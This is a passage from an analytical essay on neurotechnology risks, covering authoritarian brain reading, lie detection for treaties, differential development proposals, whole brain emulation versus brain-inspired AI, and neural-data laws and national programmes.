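Shulman's reply to the long-run argument is that free societies could use the same technology. For example, members of the security forces who swear to uphold the constitution could accept a brain interface, open to public inspection, that confirms they mean it. In the model this lowers f, and if f falls as far as r does, the balance between free and unfree countries doesn't change.

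This is possible, but free countries would find it harder. A dictator can order the army to accept implants, while a democracy would have to persuade soldiers, voters and courts, and trust whoever controlled the inspection system. If dictatorships adopt the devices twenty years earlier, the world loses some free countries during that time. A delay helps if democracies use it to design such a system, but there is little sign that any are doing so.

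#### Lie detection could help enforce treaties

Reliable lie detection could make dangerous rivalries easier to control. National leaders could state, while connected to a detector, that they had no secret weapons programme. Shulman considers this "potentially an enormous factor", and another commenter traced the idea to Bostrom.

A lie detector becomes useful to a dictator before it is accurate enough to verify a treaty. Consider a device that catches 90 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. If there is a 10 percent chance that a treaty partner is cheating, a failed test raises that only to 50 percent, which may justify an inspection but hardly a war. A dictator who tests 100,000 officials, 100 of whom are plotting, would catch 90 plotters and wrongly flag 9,990 loyal officials. That is still useful to a regime that doesn't mind dismissing or imprisoning all of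 them.

In 2008, a court in Pune, India, convicted a woman of murder partly because a scalp recording of her brain activity supposedly showed that she remembered the crime, although scientists had not established that the method worked. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that nobody could be forced to take such a test.

Critics of Conduit, a start-up that collects brain recordings so that software can turn thoughts into text, argue that mind-reading helps illegitimate rulers most, because a dictator gains far more from checking people's loyalty than a team that works together happily does. Supporters answer that voters could use it to test candidates for office. But people in power could refuse the test by citing national security, or insist on using equipment they control.

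#### Each brain may code thoughts differently

Shulman doubts that a device could easily read complex thoughts, because each person's brain develops its own way of representing them. The parts of the brain that handle raw vision vary less between people, so researchers can map them more easily.

Experiments at the University of Texas first supported and then weakened the view that differences between brains protect people from having their thoughts decoded. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. The software needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person and did barely better than chance on anyone else. Volunteers could also defeat it by thinking about something different. In 2025, Tang and Alexander Huth adapted the software to new people with about an hour of scanning, which those people could spend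 watching silent films. Differences between brains now look like an obstacle that better methods can reduce, so they seem a poor reason to expect permanent protection.

#### How many people a regime would need to control

Another commenter observed that Rafferty's scenario requires a device that is cheap, precise, and able to both read and write. Regulators might restrict implants to medical uses, and military versions might be too expensive for a whole population.

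The surgery alone would be a serious obstacle. Rafferty's second factor requires a government to control about 20 percent of its people, which is 10 million in a country of 50 million. The operation in the Paradromics trial took four hours. A surgical team that did two a day, 250 days a year, would complete 500 a year, so 2,000 teams would need a decade to operate on 10 million people. Surgical robots could speed this up.

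But a regime that mainly fears a coup could use ten teams to put implants in its 5,000 most important officials in one year. The more urgent danger is therefore compulsory testing of soldiers and officials, which needs far fewer devices than controlling a whole population and could begin with headbands.

### The proposal for differential neurotechnology development

In 2022, Milan Cvitkovic, who works on neurotechnology, proposed developing the most beneficial and protective kinds first. He thinks the technology could relieve much suffering, since disorders of the brain and mind account for about 21 percent of the global burden of disease. It could also cause addiction, strengthen authoritarian governments, or gradually change people's values. A device that raises people's earnings but slightly reduces their empathy might spread widely before anyone noticed the side effect. Wen (2024) uses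 Cvitkovic's survey of existing devices and their risks in an overview of the field.

Cvitkovic estimates that the world spends about $20 billion a year on neuroscience and about $4 billion on neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, not counting drugs. He says these figures could easily be off by 25 and 50 percent, respectively. Neuralink was the only prominent effort he found with the stated aim of changing the order in which technologies arrive. It had raised $363 million to help humans "merge" with AI. The Neurorights Foundation, which promotes legal protection for the mind, had less than $50,000 a year.

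He suggests four kinds of project:

- research and forecasting, for under $100,000 at first, on questions such as when a scanner will predict people's moral judgements with 90 percent accuracy;
- shared infrastructure, including open-source software and help with recruiting volunteers for trials, for tens of thousands to millions of dollars;
- a patent pool, for under $100,000, to stop large companies from buying up useful inventions and shelving them;
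- new companies or research organisations that build protective devices, for up to millions of dollars a year each.

One candidate is ultrasound imaging, which could give a far more detailed picture of brain activity than today's scanners. Cvitkovic thinks it might help researchers measure what people value and train AI systems accordingly. He also suggests that companies could sell advanced computer chips only to customers who pass a reliable lie detection test about their plans for the chips.

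In some cases, he prefers devices that only read the brain, because an AI system couldn't use them to take direct control of a person. To reduce consumer demand for implants, Rafferty similarly considers encouraging headsets that read the brain without surgery, but warns that good headsets might increase that demand instead. Devices that only read can protect people from mind control but still expose them to surveillance, since a government would want a cheap, accurate headset of this kind for testing its officials.

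The password that Kunz and colleagues tested is a better candidate, since it lets a paralysed person speak without exposing every imagined word. Developers could make such a password standard before the devices reach the market. It would protect users from companies and hackers, but a government that makes its own devices could leave it out.

#### Whether brain interfaces protect people from AI

Nielsen reports that some people think brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others think they are obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to dominate people.

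The case for using neurotechnology to keep up with AI is weak. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that enhancing healthy people is much harder than treating patients, and that healthy people can get most of the benefits more safely by using their eyes and hands with an ordinary computer. niplav adds in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that an interface mostly speeds up what people can already do with a keyboard. If it makes a human supervisor twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Shulman (2023) estimates in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* that such enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months. They could still help people make better decisions early on, but only if they were in wide use before advanced AI arrives.

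#### How long adoption takes

Cvitkovic looked at how long earlier technologies took to go from a first demonstration in humans to wide use. They took one to five decades, averaging about 30 years. Paralysed people first controlled computers with arrays of electrodes in their brains in 2004, which would put wide use around 2034, give or take 20 years.

Deep brain stimulation took about 40 years to develop, partly because of an unplanned delay. Surgeons tried early versions in the late 1960s, but in 1976 American regulators stopped sales until companies supplied trial data. No company would run the trials until neurologists agreed on how to measure improvement, and regulators did not approve the treatment until 1997. The rule was reasonable, but patients waited about twenty years because nobody was responsible for setting the standard for measuring improvement. Anyone who delays a medical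 implant should decide at the start who will collect the evidence needed to end the delay.

### Whole brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether to speed up its development so that it arrives before advanced AI. A copy of a human mind might keep human motives, and people understand human minds better than artificial ones.

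Bostrom objects that research on whole brain emulation might produce neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI first. Researchers would learn how parts of the brain work long before anyone could copy a whole one, and engineers could combine those ideas with ordinary software. He thinks this might be the most dangerous route to advanced AI, because it would borrow pieces of the brain without preserving human motives and would lack the clear design that might make other AI easier to control. Even if emulation came first, somebody would probably build advanced AI later, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

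In a made-up example, ordinary AI carries a 12 percent risk of catastrophe and brain-inspired AI carries 20 percent. Emulation carries 5 percent and the later transition to AI carries 4 percent, for a combined risk of 8.8 percent. If pushing for emulation has a 40 percent chance of achieving it and otherwise leads to brain-inspired AI, the total risk is 15.5 percent, compared with 12 percent without the push. The push lowers the risk only if its chance of reaching emulation is above about 71 percent.

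Bostrom concludes that promoting emulation makes sense only for someone with an unusual combination of views. They would have to be very pessimistic about controlling AI but not too worried about brain-inspired AI, competition between many powers, or a second transition. They would also have to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

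The order of other technologies matters here too. Bostrom advised in 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, but Nielsen quotes his main exception, that nanotechnology would greatly help with emulating human minds. Someone who thinks it is important to reach superintelligence through emulation might therefore want nanotechnology first.

Later writers disagree about whether the research would go wrong as Bostrom feared. Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that tiny probes throughout the brain would make emulation more likely relative to brain-inspired AI, because they would record enough detail to copy a brain without understanding it. niplav thinks better brain interfaces could lead to emulation sooner, and that fast-running copies of human researchers could then work on AI safety. Cvitkovic suggests that AI modelled on the brain might be easier to align with human values, but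 doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this in advance. Shulman expects advanced AI to arrive before emulation and then develop it quickly.

Shulman's view fits the evidence best. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is not yet a working copy. Meanwhile, AI developers have made rapid progress by training large networks on data, with only loose inspiration from the brain. Bostrom's worry is less pressing now because AI progress doesn't depend on advances in neuroscience. For the same reason, neither delaying nor speeding up brain research is likely to make emulation arrive before advanced AI.

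### Laws and national programmes

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, asks governments to protect neural data, advises against non-medical uses of the technology on children, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity. If governments followed the recommendation, medical devices would come first, and workplace and consumer devices would have to wait for safeguards. But it isn't binding, so a government that wanted to test its officials' loyalty could ignore it.

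Some rules on neural data are legally binding. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete recordings of a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. California's SB 1223, passed in September 2024, classifies neural data as sensitive personal information, according to MedCity News' *The Ethical Frontiers of Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Colorado had passed a similar law that April, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws address a gap in company policies, since a 2024 Neurorights Foundation review of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers found that 29 put no meaningful limits on their own access to users' data.

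The American laws mainly restrict companies, whereas the danger Rafferty describes comes from governments. Chile's amendment is more relevant because a constitution also binds the state. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover many uses of headbands, but it doesn't stop an employer from detecting fatigue. No major country has a specific law against forcing people to undergo brain reading. Such a law would be easy to pass now, while hardly anyone profits from the practice. Rafferty warns that governments often suspend protections in a crisis, so a legal ban would work better alongside a strong public taboo, like the one against chemical weapons.

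Export controls offer less protection for neurotechnology than for nuclear weapons. Rafferty points out that brain-computer interfaces need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium, and that foreign engineers can take apart any device that companies sell to the public. In 2021 the United States asked for comments on whether to restrict exports of brain-computer interfaces. That December it restricted sales to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, accusing them of supporting military uses of biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry".

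Government funding has moved in opposite directions in the US and China. The budget of the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which pays for tools to study the brain, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, though private investment in American companies grew. In August 2025, seven Chinese government bodies published a plan to achieve important breakthroughs in brain-computer interfaces by 2027 and to build two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The plan also promotes wearable devices that monitor workers in dangerous industries such as mining and nuclear power. These devices could save lives by warning tired miners, for example, but they also get employers and workers used to routine brain monitoring.

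China isn't far behind the United States in brain implants. In March 2025, fourteen months after Arbaugh's operation, surgeons in Shanghai implanted a device in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he soon learned to play chess with it. The Chinese device had far fewer electrodes than Neuralink's, so the gap is larger than fourteen months. Still, a ten-year American pause would very probably give China the lead.

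### Verdict on the five questions

1. The main danger comes from having the technology, since a government could begin to misuse it in any year. Surgery and side effects are risks of introducing it, but they fall mostly on patients who have agreed to them. If brain control made all governments permanent, free ones included, the political conditions on the day it arrived would matter more than anything else.

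2. Time alone improves very little. Doctors learn whether implants are safe by running trials, which a general delay would stop. A delay in compulsory and workplace uses is much easier to justify, because legislators could use it to ban forced brain reading and developers could build in locks for private thoughts.

3. Medical devices should come before consumer ones, and legal limits on governments should come before cheap, accurate headsets. Advanced AI will probably arrive before any device that can control a population, so a plan to delay neurotechnology should assume a world that already has it.

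4. A unilateral delay by democracies would probably hand the lead to China. As with surveillance, a democracy can still safely restrict abusive uses at home. Giving up medical research is riskier, because an authoritarian supplier could then set the standards and sell to other dictatorships.

5. Delays in implants can hold for decades, since companies need surgeons, trial volunteers and approval from regulators. Wearables are much harder to hold back because anyone can buy the parts, and improvements in decoding software will make existing headbands more revealing. Limits on who may require people to wear them are more likely to last than limits on making them.
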